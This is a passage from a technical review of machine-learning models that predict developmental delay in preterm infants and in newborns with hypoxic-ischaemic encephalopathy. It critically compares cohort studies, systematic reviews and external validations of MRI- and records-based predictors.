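Predicting the Bayley-III score itself makes better use of the data than predicting a yes-or-no label. A label with a cutoff of 85 groups a score of 84 with a score of 60 but separates it from 86, while a continuous target lets the model learn from the exact scores of all 619 children. Researchers can still calculate a child's risk from the predicted score. If the predicted cognitive score is 95 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11, the chance that the true score is below 85 is about 18%. This approach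 needs no rebalancing, but the assumption that errors follow a bell curve needs to be checked at low scores, where there are few children.

So far the gains are small. Styll and colleagues' lowest squared errors for SwiFT were 119 for cognition, 205 for language and 90 for movement, about 3%, 13% and 13% below the approximate errors from predicting the average score for every child.

Joint prediction of all three outcomes has more support. It raised SwiFT's AUC by 3 to 8.5 percentage points in all 12 comparisons with separate networks. The comparisons use the same infants, so they are far from independent, but none of Styll and colleagues' other changes helped as consistently. The three scores correlate at 0.52 to 0.63, which probably helps explain the gain.

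Only data from more delayed children would address the shortage. The uncertainty in an AUC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, so halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many delayed children, or 124. At a prevalence of 5%, researchers would have to scan and follow up nearly 2,500 babies to find that many. Among very preterm infants like those in London, about 650 would be enough, though a network trained on them might not work for full-term babies.

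## Other single-cohort studies and what systematic reviews find in them

Styll and colleagues trained their transformer mostly on healthy babies born at term. Other groups have studied infants at higher risk, usually with simpler models and sometimes with a different scan or outcome. Several also tested whether adding the scan improved a model that used only the baby's medical records, and this comparison matters more than the choice of network. In the smallest cohort the scan seemed to help a lot, but in the largest it left the AUC almost unchanged.

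### Thirty-three infants and three rounds of training

He, Li and colleagues (2020), a group in Cincinnati, tried to compensate for the shortage of infants by training one network three times, on different people each time. In *A multi-task, multi-stage deep transfer learning model for early prediction of neurodevelopment*, they reduced each resting-state fMRI scan to the 4,005 correlations between 90 brain regions. They first trained the network to tell autistic from non-autistic people in scans of 884 older children and adults. They then trained it to compress and rebuild the correlations of 291 newborns, which requires no test scores. Finally, they added 84 items from each infant's medical records and trained it to predict cognitive, language and motor delay together in 33 very preterm infants who had taken the Bayley-III at two years.

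They could test the predictions only on those 33 infants. Five had cognitive delay, seven had language delay and five had motor delay, counting a score of exactly 85 as delayed. The table shows the average AUC over 50 repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

| Data given to the network | Cognitive | Language | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records only | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| fMRI only | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
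| Both | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Adding fMRI to the records improved the AUC for all three outcomes, and He and colleagues report all three gains as statistically significant. But only five of the 33 infants had a cognitive delay, which gives 140 pairs of one delayed child and one other. The AUC is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, so the cognitive gain of 0.07 amounts to about ten pairs. Ranking one delayed child above ten more of the others would produce it. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the cognitive AUC is about 0.64 to 1. The significance tests don't reflect this uncertainty because they compare repeated runs on the same 33 infants.

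Predicting the three outcomes jointly also gave AUCs 0.06 to 0.12 higher than training a separate network for each. SwiFT, a very different network, improved with joint prediction too, although one of the two results is based on very few children.

Most of the group's other models scored below 0.86, which suggests that figure was optimistic. A systematic review, *Machine learning techniques for predicting neurodevelopmental impairments in premature infants* (2025), lists three models for cognitive delay, each developed with 103 to 110 infants, that had AUCs of 0.74 or 0.75. A fourth, developed with 80 infants, had an AUC of 0.81. A model for motor delay, with 224 infants, had an AUC of 0.69. These models used different scans and methods, so cohort size may not be the only reason for the lower figures. The exception is a 2021 model that combined two kinds of brain connection with clinical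 data from 261 infants. Its accuracy was 87 to 88% for all three outcomes, but accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many children were delayed. The group has continued to combine several kinds of MRI, most recently in *Joint Self-Supervised and Supervised Contrastive Learning for Multimodal MRI Data* (2023).

### Ultrasound and the records in Nova Scotia

Hospitals already take head ultrasounds of nearly all very preterm infants, so a network that could extract more information from them would cost little to use. In *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Neurodevelopmental Outcome in Very Preterm Infants*, Ahmad, Guida and colleagues (2024) studied 619 children born before 31 weeks in Nova Scotia (coincidentally the same number as in SwiFT's study). At age three, 178 of them (29%) had an impairment, defined as cerebral palsy, blindness, deafness or a Bayley-III score more than one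 standard deviation below the mean in any domain.

The network was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over an image to detect patterns. Ahmad and colleagues pretrained it on ordinary photographs. They used up to nine ultrasound images per infant, from three angles at each of three ages. For comparison, they trained an elastic net on the medical records. An elastic net is a form of regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors, often to zero. They held back 10% of the infants for testing, kept all of each infant's images in either the training set or the test set, and repeated the split ten times.

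| Model | AUC | AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound images only | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Images and medical records | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Medical records only | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Adding the images to the records did not improve the AUC but raised the AUPRC a lot, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude from the AUPRC that the combined network was better. Both results can be right, because the AUPRC depends mostly on the infants with the highest predicted risks. The combined network may have identified the clearest cases better but ranked the remaining infants less accurately.

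The gap in AUPRC between the two models could be due entirely to a difference in their test sets. Ahmad and colleagues resampled the test sets so that about half the infants were impaired, which raises the AUPRC expected from random guessing from 0.29 to 0.50. They don't say whether they tested the elastic net on the same rebalanced sets. If the predicted risks for impaired and unimpaired infants followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.72 would have an AUPRC of about 0.71 in a balanced test set but only 0.51 at the natural prevalence. Reporting both models' AUPRC on the same infants at a prevalence of 29% would show whether the test sets explain the gap.

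The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. The combined model's AUC has an interval of 0.67 to 0.74, but even if the researchers had tested all 619 infants once, the interval should extend about 0.05 on either side of the estimate. The paper's highest AUC, 0.78, warrants even more caution. It came from images taken from the front angle at six weeks, is the best result from nine such models, and has an interval of 0.66 to 0.87.

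The "records only" model also used information from the scans, because the medical records included whether a radiologist had seen a severe bleed or white matter damage on ultrasound. Of the 46 infants with a severe bleed, 34 were later impaired, as were 25 of the 29 with white matter damage. So the study mostly tests whether a network can extract more from the images than the radiologist had already recorded, and as measured by AUC, it could not. To test how much worse doctors would predict without any ultrasound, the study would have needed a third model that used the records with all the scan findings removed.

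At most 59 of the 178 impaired children had a severe bleed or white matter damage, and fewer if some had both. At least two thirds had neither, which left many cases for a network to find.

### Structural MRI and two unusual labels

Su, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of early developmental status using neonatal structural MRI radiomics*, took 1,064 measurements of shape, brightness and texture from the whole brain in each of 93 newborns in Xiamen, China. All of the babies had an MRI for medical reasons, but none had a major brain lesion, and two thirds were preterm. Ten algorithms each predicted a developmental score, and an eleventh combined their predictions (stacking).

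The main measure was R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. A model that gives every child the average score has an R² of about zero, and a worse one has a negative R². The stacked model had an R² of 0.24 with the scans and −0.01 with clinical data alone. This comparison exaggerates how much the predictions depend on the scans, because one of the ten algorithms, a random forest, had an R² of 0.19 with clinical data alone and 0.27 with the scans added. The clinical data were therefore useful, but the stacked model made poor use of them. The best model with scans had an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for the best model without them. That gain is uncertain, because there were only 93 infants and the best models were picked after seeing the results.

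An R² of this size is believable. In *Brain MRI before and at term equivalent age*, Pagnozzi, Pannek and colleagues (2025) studied 100 very preterm infants and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.56 between brain structure and outcomes at two years, which correspond to 14 to 31% of the variation in outcomes. Scans taken before term-equivalent age predicted outcomes at least as well as later ones, which could spare some families a trip back to hospital.

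The larger problem with the Xiamen study is its outcome measure. Su and colleagues used each child's earliest result on the Griffiths scales, another developmental test. The median age at testing was five months (range 2 to 27), and a score at five months is a weak predictor of delay at two years. The scores also look odd. A quotient of 100 means a child's development matches their age, yet these high-risk infants averaged 130 for language and 92 for movement. Su and colleagues fairly call their work an estimate of early developmental status, and it shouldn't count as evidence that MRI can predict later delay.

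Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained GloResNet, a small CNN, on structural scans of 128 infants from the Connectome cohort, 54 of whom they labelled as injured according to a radiology score. They used no developmental test, so their "prediction of brain injury" reproduces a judgement about the brain's condition and does not forecast how the child will develop. Even a perfect GloResNet would be about as informative as the radiology score, and many children with mild injury on MRI develop normally.

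GloResNet's AUC averaged 0.83 over five folds, but in their conclusion Yuan and colleagues quote the best fold's AUC of 0.861, sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 87%. The accuracy they give for that fold, 81.82%, is hard to explain, because a fifth of 128 infants is 25 or 26, and no whole number of correct answers out of either total gives that figure. They also compared designs on the same folds that supplied the final results, so even the average is probably somewhat too high. The injuries GloResNet missed were mainly small spots in the white matter, and these may have disappeared when the researchers shrank the scans.

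Yuan and colleagues also tested two transformers on these scans, which reached AUCs of only 0.54 and 0.59. This fits the general view that transformers need more data than small CNNs. The result is weak evidence about how well transformers predict delay, because the label was different and the paper does not mention giving them the medical pretraining that helped GloResNet. Transformers are still rare in this field, and none of the 26 studies in *Machine learning techniques for predicting neurodevelopmental impairments in premature infants* used one.

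### How far the records go on their own

In *Prediction of 2-Year Cognitive Outcomes in Very Preterm Infants*, Bowe, Lightbody and colleagues (2023) used Swedish national register data on 1,062 very preterm children, without MRI. The Irish-led team defined cognitive delay as a Bayley-III score below 90, because healthy Swedish children average about 104 on the test. By this definition, 231 children (22%) had a delay. The team trained four kinds of model on 70% of the children and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression with 26 predictors did best, with an AUC of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.83). This is similar to the AUCs of the Cincinnati models, which used about 100 infants, though the children and the definition of delay were different.

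The most important predictor was the language the family spoke at home, which was Scandinavian for 75% of the children with typical scores and 52% of those with delay. Some of this difference may reflect poverty or recent immigration, and some may come from testing children in a language they don't hear at home. Other strong predictors were a long hospital stay, low birth weight and not receiving breast milk at discharge, which Bowe and colleagues think partly reflect how ill the baby had been. The model also used some information from scans, as the severity of any bleeding on ultrasound was among the top ten predictors.

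At the threshold Bowe and colleagues propose, a predicted risk of 20%, the model had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 46%. It would flag 62% of all very preterm infants, and about a third of those flagged would have a delay. Because they had used SMOTE to raise the share of delayed children in the training data from 22% to 41%, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of about 9% by the prevalence formula, which is only a rough guide after SMOTE. They also chose the model and lowered the threshold after seeing results from the test children, so the sensitivity and specificity may be slightly too high.

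The Nova Scotia researchers also tried predicting outcomes from the records without an image network. Afifi, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Neurodevelopmental Outcomes in Very Preterm Infants*, compared four methods in 663 children, 195 of whom were impaired at age three. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.79 and logistic regression 0.73, but with only about 132 test children, the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Agreement among the four models was more informative. Of the 58 children whom no model flagged, 5 (9%) were impaired, and of the 25 whom all four flagged, 20 (80%) were. By subtraction, about 14 of the 49 children on whom the models disagreed (29%) were impaired. This is the same rate as in the whole cohort, so the models together gave no useful information for over a third of the test children.

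Demirci, Kittler and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting mental and psychomotor delay in very pre-term infants using machine learning*, studied 1,109 very preterm infants in New York. Using only medical data from around birth, their model had a balanced accuracy of 62% for mental delay and 61% for psychomotor delay. Adding developmental checks made between 1 and 22 months raised these to 72% and 73%, but delayed the prediction until the checks were done.

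The table lists the main results. Readers can't use the figures to rank the studies, because the children and outcomes differ, but they can compare the last two columns within each row.

| Study | Scan | Infants | Outcome and prevalence | Test | With scan | Records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Resting-state fMRI | 33 | Cognitive score of 85 or lower at 2 years, 15% | Five-fold cross-validation, 50 repeats | AUC 0.86 | AUC 0.79 |
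| Ahmad and colleagues | Ultrasound | 619 | Any impairment at 3 years, 29% | Ten random splits, 10% held back | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.72 |
| Su and colleagues | Structural MRI | 93 | Griffiths score, median age 5 months | Nested cross-validation | R² 0.24 | R² −0.01 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Structural MRI | 128 | Radiology score, 42% injured | Five-fold cross-validation | AUC 0.83 | Not reported |
| Bowe and colleagues | No MRI | 1,062 | Cognitive score below 90 at 2 years, 22% | One random split, 30% held back | Not tested | AUC 0.77 |
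| Afifi and colleagues | No image network | 663 | Any impairment at 3 years, 29% | One random split, 20% held back | Not tested | AUC 0.79 |

The two studies in which MRI improved on the records included 126 infants together, and one of them used scores from early infancy. The only large comparison used ultrasound, which shows diffuse white matter damage poorly. MRI may therefore still add something useful, but nobody has shown this in a large enough cohort.

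If MRI helps, it will probably help most in predicting motor problems. Haider, Tsanas and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical learning to identify and characterise neurodevelopmental outcomes at 2 years*, sorted 27,261 English children born before 32 weeks into groups according to the problems their parents reported. About 85% had typical development, 8% had mainly communication problems, 4% had mainly motor problems and 3% had problems in several areas. Brain injuries seen around birth were the best predictors of the last two groups. Birth weight, gestational age, sex and neighbourhood deprivation were all stronger predictors of communication problems than medical complications were. A study that groups all impairments together, as the Nova Scotia studies did, could therefore miss a benefit of scans for motor problems.

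### What the reviews found

*Machine learning techniques for predicting neurodevelopmental impairments in premature infants* covers studies published from 2018 to 2023. Most had fewer than 300 infants, and the review lists the lack of external validation as a shared weakness. Some of the best results came from small cohorts. One study of 60 infants had a sensitivity and specificity of 100% for cognitive delay. Another, of 127 infants, is listed with a sensitivity of 100% and a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged children who are not delayed) of 99.1%. Those two figures can't describe the same set of predictions, because if a model misses no delayed child, its negative predictive value must also be 100%. The largest study used only clinical data from 13,751 infants and had an AUC of 0.75.

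This pattern can appear even if every researcher is careful. Results from small cohorts vary more by chance, and researchers are more likely to write up the good ones. There are exceptions, such as an AUC of 0.87 in a study of 692 infants. But the review also mentions a failed attempt to reproduce a study of 46 infants that had predicted Bayley-III scores from diffusion MRI.

The review's main conclusion is that models using several kinds of data generally outperform those using one. Most of the individual studies report this, but researchers are usually proposing the combined model, so they have an incentive to show that it performs better. The review also lists the cohort size of He and colleagues' 2020 model as 291, which is the number of newborns without outcome data. Only 33 infants had scores to predict.

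An earlier search of the literature up to February 2022 found only 11 studies. The reviewers graded them on the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, which is meant for cohort studies in general and doesn't cover overfitting or calibration. Both reviews describe the field as promising.

In *Prediction of Developmental Outcomes in Preterm Infants*, Meijer, Breedveld and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that predict development after very preterm birth or a birth weight of 1,500 grams or less, whether or not the models used machine learning or scans. They found 38 publications up to June 2024, with 99 new models and 18 external validations of 11 existing models. They rated the risk of bias as high for all of them, mainly because of how researchers had defined or measured the outcome and analysed the data. They therefore declined to recommend any model as the most accurate.

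The difference comes largely from their assessment tool, PROBAST, which is designed for prediction models. It has 20 questions in four areas:

- **Participants:** whether the researchers drew on a suitable source of data and left out the right people.
- **Predictors:** whether they measured these in the same way for everyone, without knowing the outcome, and whether the information would be available when a doctor needed the prediction.
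- **Outcome:** whether they defined it in advance, measured it in the same way for everyone, and kept examiners unaware of the predictors.
- **Analysis:** whether there were enough affected people, how the researchers dealt with missing data and chose predictors, and whether they checked calibration and overfitting.

A high risk of bias in one area is enough to make the overall rating high, so models with the same rating can differ in quality, and any one of them may still predict well. But because every model was rated high risk, readers can't assume that the published results are accurate. Some of the faults are also hard to avoid. For example, a psychologist who tests a two-year-old will often know that the child was born at 25 weeks, and may know about a brain injury too.

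### Faults that recur

Meijer and colleagues' summary gives no count of individual faults, but the studies above show how the common ones arise.

The most basic problem is having too few affected children for the number of predictors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 affected children, and preferably 20, for each predictor that researchers consider. Bowe and colleagues had 162 delayed children in their training data and considered 90 predictors, which is fewer than two children for each. Afifi and colleagues had about 156 for 61 predictors. He and colleagues considered more than 4,000 correlations and had five children with cognitive delay. Pretraining and methods that shrink weak predictors reduce the problem, and the rule doesn't apply neatly to large neural networks, but no method can learn much about delay from five delayed children.

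Loss to follow-up is harder to fix afterwards. Of the 51 infants with usable scans in He and colleagues' final cohort, 18 had no developmental test at two years. Five of the remaining 33 (15%) had cognitive delay. Depending on how many of the missing 18 also had it, the share of all 51 could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. If the missing children differ from the others, the model learns from an unrepresentative group, and testing the model won't expose the problem because those children are missing from the test data too. It is hard to guess the direction of the error, since families may stop attending because their child is doing well or because life with a disabled child is hard.

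In Sweden, the shortage of testing outside the big cities meant that most of the children in the study lived in three urban areas, and most were born before 28 weeks. Bowe and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated the rate of delay. The study also left out 59 children who came to the appointment but didn't complete the test. Some refused, but 13 were unable to do it and may have been among the most impaired. Much better follow-up is possible, at least in a small province with one programme. In Nova Scotia, Afifi and colleagues had outcomes for 93% of the survivors.

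Researchers can also leak information by choosing predictors before they split the data. Suppose Su and colleagues' 1,064 measurements had been independent noise. In 93 infants, the ten most correlated with the scores would still have correlations of about 0.3. If researchers picked those ten using all 93 infants and then ran cross-validation, the model would appear to explain roughly a third of the variation in scores. The held-out infants' data were used to choose the measurements, so those infants can't provide a fair test. Real measurements are strongly correlated with each other, which makes the effect smaller, but it can easily be as large as the R² of 0.24 that Su and colleagues reported.

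They avoided this mistake with nested cross-validation. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the infants and ran a second cross-validation within the rest to choose measurements and settings. They used the held-out infants only to test the finished model. A more elaborate version of the model, tested on a single split instead, had an R² of 0.53. They rightly treat that figure as exploratory, because one lucky split of 93 infants could produce much of the difference.

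Bowe and colleagues may have made the mistake to some degree. They describe choosing predictors before they describe splitting the children into training and test sets, and they seem to have filled in missing values using the full dataset. With over 1,000 children and only 90 predictors, the resulting bias is probably small. They also call the test on the held-back 30% "external validation", although by the usual definition it was internal.

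Missing calibration results are the easiest omission to correct, since checking calibration requires no new infants. Among the studies in the table that predicted a yes-or-no outcome, only Afifi and colleagues report calibration plots, and found no clear difference between their four methods. The others report rankings and error rates. Most of them also rebalanced or reweighted their training data, which makes the missing plots a bigger concern.

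## Tests on infants from other hospitals

A neonatal unit considering a prediction model needs to know how well it works on the unit's own babies. Cross-validation in another hospital's cohort doesn't measure this, so the model also needs external validation. Researchers have externally validated models for HIE, with an AUC of 0.77 in one study and 0.92 in another. Both tests were fairly easy because the new hospitals belonged to the same study as the hospitals used for training. There is much less evidence for very preterm infants.

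### Why a model can fail elsewhere

The brightness of a voxel in a structural MRI has no fixed unit. It depends on the magnet, the receiving coil and the timing of the radio pulses, so the same brain can look different on two machines. Researchers often rescale each scan so that its values run from 0 to 1. This evens out overall brightness but not the contrast between grey and white matter, which a network may rely on. In *Hierarchical detection of neonatal brain pathologies using a two-stage deep learning framework*, Ampiah, Malalanirainy and Crimi (2026) rescaled scans from one children's hospital in Basel this way. They point out that rescaling does not correct for differences between hospitals, and that they have not tested their network anywhere else.

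ComBat, a stronger correction, works on measurements such as the volume of a brain region. It assumes that

measurement = value expected for the baby's age and sex + hospital's shift + hospital's scale × individual variation

and it estimates each hospital's shift and scale from a batch of scans, then removes them. A new hospital therefore has to collect a batch before it can correct its first baby's scan. Hospitals also differ in how ill their babies are. If one hospital treats the sickest infants, their brains will differ on average from those elsewhere, and ComBat may remove part of that real difference along with the scanner's effect. Hu and colleagues call this overcorrection. They want researchers to show that a correction preserves real developmental differences as well as reducing artefacts.

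Functional MRI has further problems. Sleeping, awake and sedated infants may be in different brain states, and hospitals differ in how they keep babies still. Scan length matters too. Suppose the correlation between two brain regions has a reliability of r = 0.6 when researchers measure it over 15 minutes, the length of the Connectome scans. For a scan k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of

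k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

so a five-minute scan (k = 1/3) would have a reliability of only 0.33. A network trained on the long scans would get much noisier input from the short ones.

A network can also do worse at a new hospital if that hospital scans babies at a different age. In HIE, diffusion changes fade after about a week, so a network trained on scans from day 5 could mistake a badly injured brain on day 10 for a healthy one. The best time to scan is uncertain. *Neonatal encephalopathy*, a study of a few dozen infants with HIE, found that scans at two to six weeks predicted development better than scans in the first week. A network can also learn to rely on age instead of signs of injury. The healthy children in Ampiah and colleagues' data were 16 months old on average, while those with HIE or hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain) were about 5 months old. A network could tell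 many of them apart by age alone, and would then do worse at a hospital that scanned both groups at the same age.

Case mix, the range of illness among a hospital's patients, can change a model's AUC even if the scanners are identical. Glass, Wood and colleagues studied 424 American infants with moderate or severe HIE in *Predictors of Death or Severe Impairment in Neonates With Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* (2024). Doctors had graded the HIE as severe in 58% of the infants who died or became severely impaired and in 14% of the others, so the grade alone has an AUC of 0.72. At a hospital that treated only moderate cases, every infant would have the same grade, and the grade's AUC would be 0.5. A network that had mainly learned to recognise severe HIE would lose accuracy there for the same reason.

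The outcome can also differ between hospitals, because they use different tests and norms and assess children at different ages. If the outcome includes death, it also depends on when doctors withdraw intensive care. Doctors may withdraw care partly because of a bad scan, and then a model that predicts death from the scan will look accurate. The same model may be less accurate at a hospital that continues treatment for longer.

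### Three levels of validation

Hu and colleagues' September 2026 review proposes three levels of evidence for models that use infant fMRI.

1. **Methodological integrity.** Researchers keep all of one infant's scans on the same side of the split, prevent leaks during processing, compare the model with suitable baselines and report its uncertainty.
2. **External generalisation.** They test the model at hospitals left out of training or in a new group of infants, report results by age, and check whether factors such as movement explain them.
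3. **Biological convergence.** They show that what the model has learned agrees with independent evidence, for example from other types of scan.

A test at another hospital is hard to interpret without a result from infants at the original hospital whom the model was not trained on. Ampiah and colleagues cite an HIE model whose AUC fell from 0.87 in training to 0.80 on external validation. Some or all of that drop could be overfitting, which would also have appeared with new infants at the original hospital.

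Biological convergence, the third and highest level, matters less to a hospital than its rank suggests. A model with a convincing biological explanation may still give bad forecasts, and doctors could safely use a model that nobody could explain if it had kept its accuracy and calibration at twenty hospitals. Biological convergence is more useful for research and for guessing where a model might fail before anyone has tested it there.

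### AI-OPiNE at two held-out hospitals

*Artificial Intelligence Outcome Prediction in Neonates with Encephalopathy (AI-OPiNE)* (2024) reports the clearest external test of a deep network. The test used brain scans and two-year outcomes from 414 newborns at 17 institutions in HEAL, an American trial of the drug erythropoietin for moderate or severe HIE. Of these newborns, 198 (48%) died or had some impairment at two years. The trial defined impairment broadly, counting a cognitive score of 85 to 89 as mild impairment.

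*Outcome Prediction in Neonates with Encephalopathy (OPiNE)* (Lew, Calabrese and colleagues, 2024) describes AI-OPiNE, a convolutional network. The network takes two structural and two diffusion images of each brain and reduces them to a list of features through four blocks of filters. It then adds the baby's sex, gestational age, the volume of injured brain tissue and whether the baby received erythropoietin. Two final layers calculate a risk from the combined list.

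The researchers held back all 41 infants from two of the hospitals. They also held back 41 infants from the other 15 hospitals and used the remaining 332 to train and tune the network.

| Test infants | Number | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 15 training hospitals | 41 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.86) | 63% |
| From the two held-out hospitals | 41 | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.90) | 78% |

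The network's AUC was 0.03 higher at the new hospitals, which is encouraging, but 41 infants are too few to rule out a substantial drop. Judging by the published intervals, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.16 to +0.22.

Researchers could get a much more precise estimate from the same data by leaving out each of the 17 hospitals in turn, training on the other 16 and testing on the one left out. All 414 infants would have a prediction from a network trained without data from their hospital. The interval for the AUC would shrink from about ±0.14 to about ±0.05, although the result would describe 17 slightly different networks rather than a single finished one.

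The accuracies are harder to trust than the AUCs, because Lew and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set. They took the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which fits it to chance patterns in the same infants used to measure accuracy. With 41 infants, about half of them affected, a model with no predictive ability would average about 59% accuracy under this procedure instead of 50%. AI-OPiNE does better than chance, because the intervals for both its AUCs exclude 0.5, but its accuracy in new infants with a fixed threshold would probably be lower than reported.

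Choosing a new threshold can also hide a calibration problem. If every predicted risk at the two new hospitals were twice as high as it should be, the procedure would select a higher threshold and the accuracy would stay the same. A hospital that had just started using the network could not choose a threshold this way, because it would not know for two years which infants were affected. External validation, as usually defined, requires a fixed threshold, so only the AUC from the two new hospitals qualifies as external validation.

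The 63% accuracy is also strange given the AUC of 0.74. With that AUC, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 64% on the same test set, and one normally gives 68% or more. Accuracy at the best threshold could still be 63% if there were unequal numbers of affected and unaffected infants and the threshold favoured the smaller group. Otherwise, the AUC and the accuracy must come from different calculations.

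### Why a shared trial protocol makes this a mild test

All 17 hospitals followed the same trial protocol. Glass and colleagues report that the hospitals used magnets of the same strength, matched their scanning sequences and aimed to scan every infant between 96 and 144 hours after birth. The infants had to meet the same entry criteria, and the examiners who tested them at two years had the same training and renewed their certification every year. However, Lew and colleagues note in their description of the data, *HEAL trial neonatal MRI cohort used in AI-OPiNE study* (2024), that scanner makes varied.

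The test therefore shows that AI-OPiNE probably works despite some differences in equipment and patients. It provides no evidence about scans from day 10, other scanning sequences or infants with mild HIE. Rajeshwari, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Neonatal MRI Interpretation*, count differences in scanning protocols among the main obstacles to using such networks, but the HEAL protocol removed most of these differences. Lew and colleagues write that the network does not generalise to mild HIE, recommend testing it at each site before clinical use, and state that it is not a cleared medical device.

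A hospital would also want to know whether the network improves on the tools its doctors already have. *Evan Calabrese, MD, PhD, Presents Multimodal Artificial Intelligence-based Outcome Prediction*, the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging's account of a talk by one of the developers, describes the network's performance as moderate and comparable to an existing scoring system, although the abstract calls it "high".

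On the first day, doctors in the trial graded each infant's electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, as normal, discontinuous or severely abnormal. These grades alone have an AUC of 0.86 for death or severe impairment, calculated from Glass and colleagues' counts. AI-OPiNE's AUC of 0.77 isn't directly comparable because it is for death or any impairment, and milder impairment is harder to predict. AI-OPiNE also used neither the EEG nor the doctors' grade of HIE, so its results don't show whether the network would improve predictions based on them.

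### A harder test in Britain

Glass and colleagues tested models from the same trial on ordinary patients in another country. The models were decision trees, which sort infants by a few yes-or-no questions, and they relied on people's readings of the scans. Although the models did not use deep learning, the test shows how much results can change between the two settings.

Glass and colleagues built two decision trees on 70% of the HEAL infants and tested them on the other 30%, then on a British cohort of 365 infants who met local guidelines for cooling. One tree used information from the first day and predicted death or severe impairment if an infant had a severely abnormal EEG, very acidic blood and no signs of life five minutes after birth (an Apgar score of 0). The other used information available after cooling and made the same prediction if the EEG was severely abnormal and MRI showed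 injury in at least two of three deep brain regions.

| Tree | Measure | HEAL, training | HEAL, held back | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Sensitivity | 27% | 22% | 7% |
| First day | Positive predictive value | 95% | 78% | 46% |
| After cooling | Sensitivity | 46% | 57% | 38% |
| After cooling | Positive predictive value | 92% | 93% | 83% |

About 19% of the British infants died or had severe impairment, compared with 25% in HEAL, but this difference explains very little of the decline in the first-day tree's positive predictive value. If the tree's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the lower prevalence would have reduced that value only from 95% to 94%. Part of the decline had already appeared in the held-back HEAL infants, so that part was probably due to overfitting or chance. The British figure is also imprecise because the tree flagged only about 13 infants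 there. The exact counts are uncertain because the published percentages for this tree imply 384 British infants, not 365.

A difference in how brain activity was measured probably explains much of the rest. HEAL hospitals mostly used full EEGs from the first 24 hours, while the British cohort had only a simplified recording from the first six hours. Some infants' brain activity is very abnormal soon after birth and then recovers, so "severely abnormal" may have meant something different in the two countries. Both groups of researchers scored injury on MRI in much the same way, which may be why the tree that used MRI held up better.

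This is modest support for scan-based prediction. But in both countries, people judged from the images whether a region was injured, and a radiologist can allow for an unfamiliar scanner. AI-OPiNE works directly from the voxels, so a change of scanner may affect it more. Scans from this British cohort, with the model's threshold fixed beforehand, would provide a much stronger test than the two held-out American hospitals did.

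### Diffusion kurtosis in mild HIE

Yesil (2026), in *AI Predicts Two-Year Outcomes in Mild Neonatal HIE*, summarises a study in *Radiology* that followed 740 infants with mild HIE from four hospitals to age two. The researchers developed machine learning models on 510 of them and tested the models on an external group of 230. They counted an outcome as adverse if a child had any Bayley-III score below 85, cerebral palsy or epilepsy that needed treatment.

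The models used seven clinical variables and 49 measurements from diffusion kurtosis imaging. Ordinary diffusion MRI assumes that the distances water molecules travel follow a bell curve. Cell membranes and other barriers distort that curve, and kurtosis measures the distortion. The scanner records the signal S at several strengths of diffusion weighting, b, and software fits

ln S(b) = ln S(0) − b × D + b² × D² × K / 6

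where D is how freely the water moves and K is the kurtosis. K is zero for free water and rises as the tissue becomes more complex. Estimating it takes at least two strengths of weighting besides b = 0, so hospitals need extra images and special software.

In the external group, the model that combined scans and clinical data had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for clinical data alone and 0.86 for scans alone. Both differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than any of the single-cohort studies provide that adding MRI to clinical data improves prediction, because the models had not trained on any of the external infants, 80 of whom had an adverse outcome.

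Caution is still needed because the four hospitals took part in one prospective study, so they probably shared a scanning protocol, as the HEAL hospitals did. Adverse outcomes were also almost equally common in the development group (35.7%) and the external group (34.8%), so the test involved little change in case mix.

An AUC of 0.92 is surprisingly high for this outcome. Even in the mostly healthy Connectome cohort, between 18% and 28% of children had a delay in at least one domain. If the background rate was similar at these four hospitals, half or more of the adverse outcomes may have had little to do with HIE. Many would be language scores slightly below 85, which depend partly on the child's home and on chance variation in testing. A newborn scan and seven clinical variables should not predict such scores very well. The result may be right, but another group should repeat it before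 any hospital relies on it.

The model also sorted the external infants into three risk groups.

| Risk group | Infants | Adverse outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| Intermediate | 126 | 42 | 33% |
| High | 43 | 38 | 88% |

All 61 low-risk infants were unaffected, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of unaffected infants runs from 94.1% to 100%, because 0.941⁶¹ is about 2.5%. As many as one low-risk infant in 17 could therefore have an adverse outcome, which weakens Yesil's claim that doctors can "confidently avoid" unnecessary treatment for these infants. The interval also assumes that the researchers fixed the cut-off for low risk before they saw the external results. If they had chosen it to exclude every affected infant, the true rate of adverse outcomes would probably be higher.

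The intermediate group contained over half of the infants. A third of the infants in this group had an adverse outcome, almost the same proportion as in the whole external group, so their parents would learn practically nothing from the result.

### Carrying the results to a hospital with fewer affected infants

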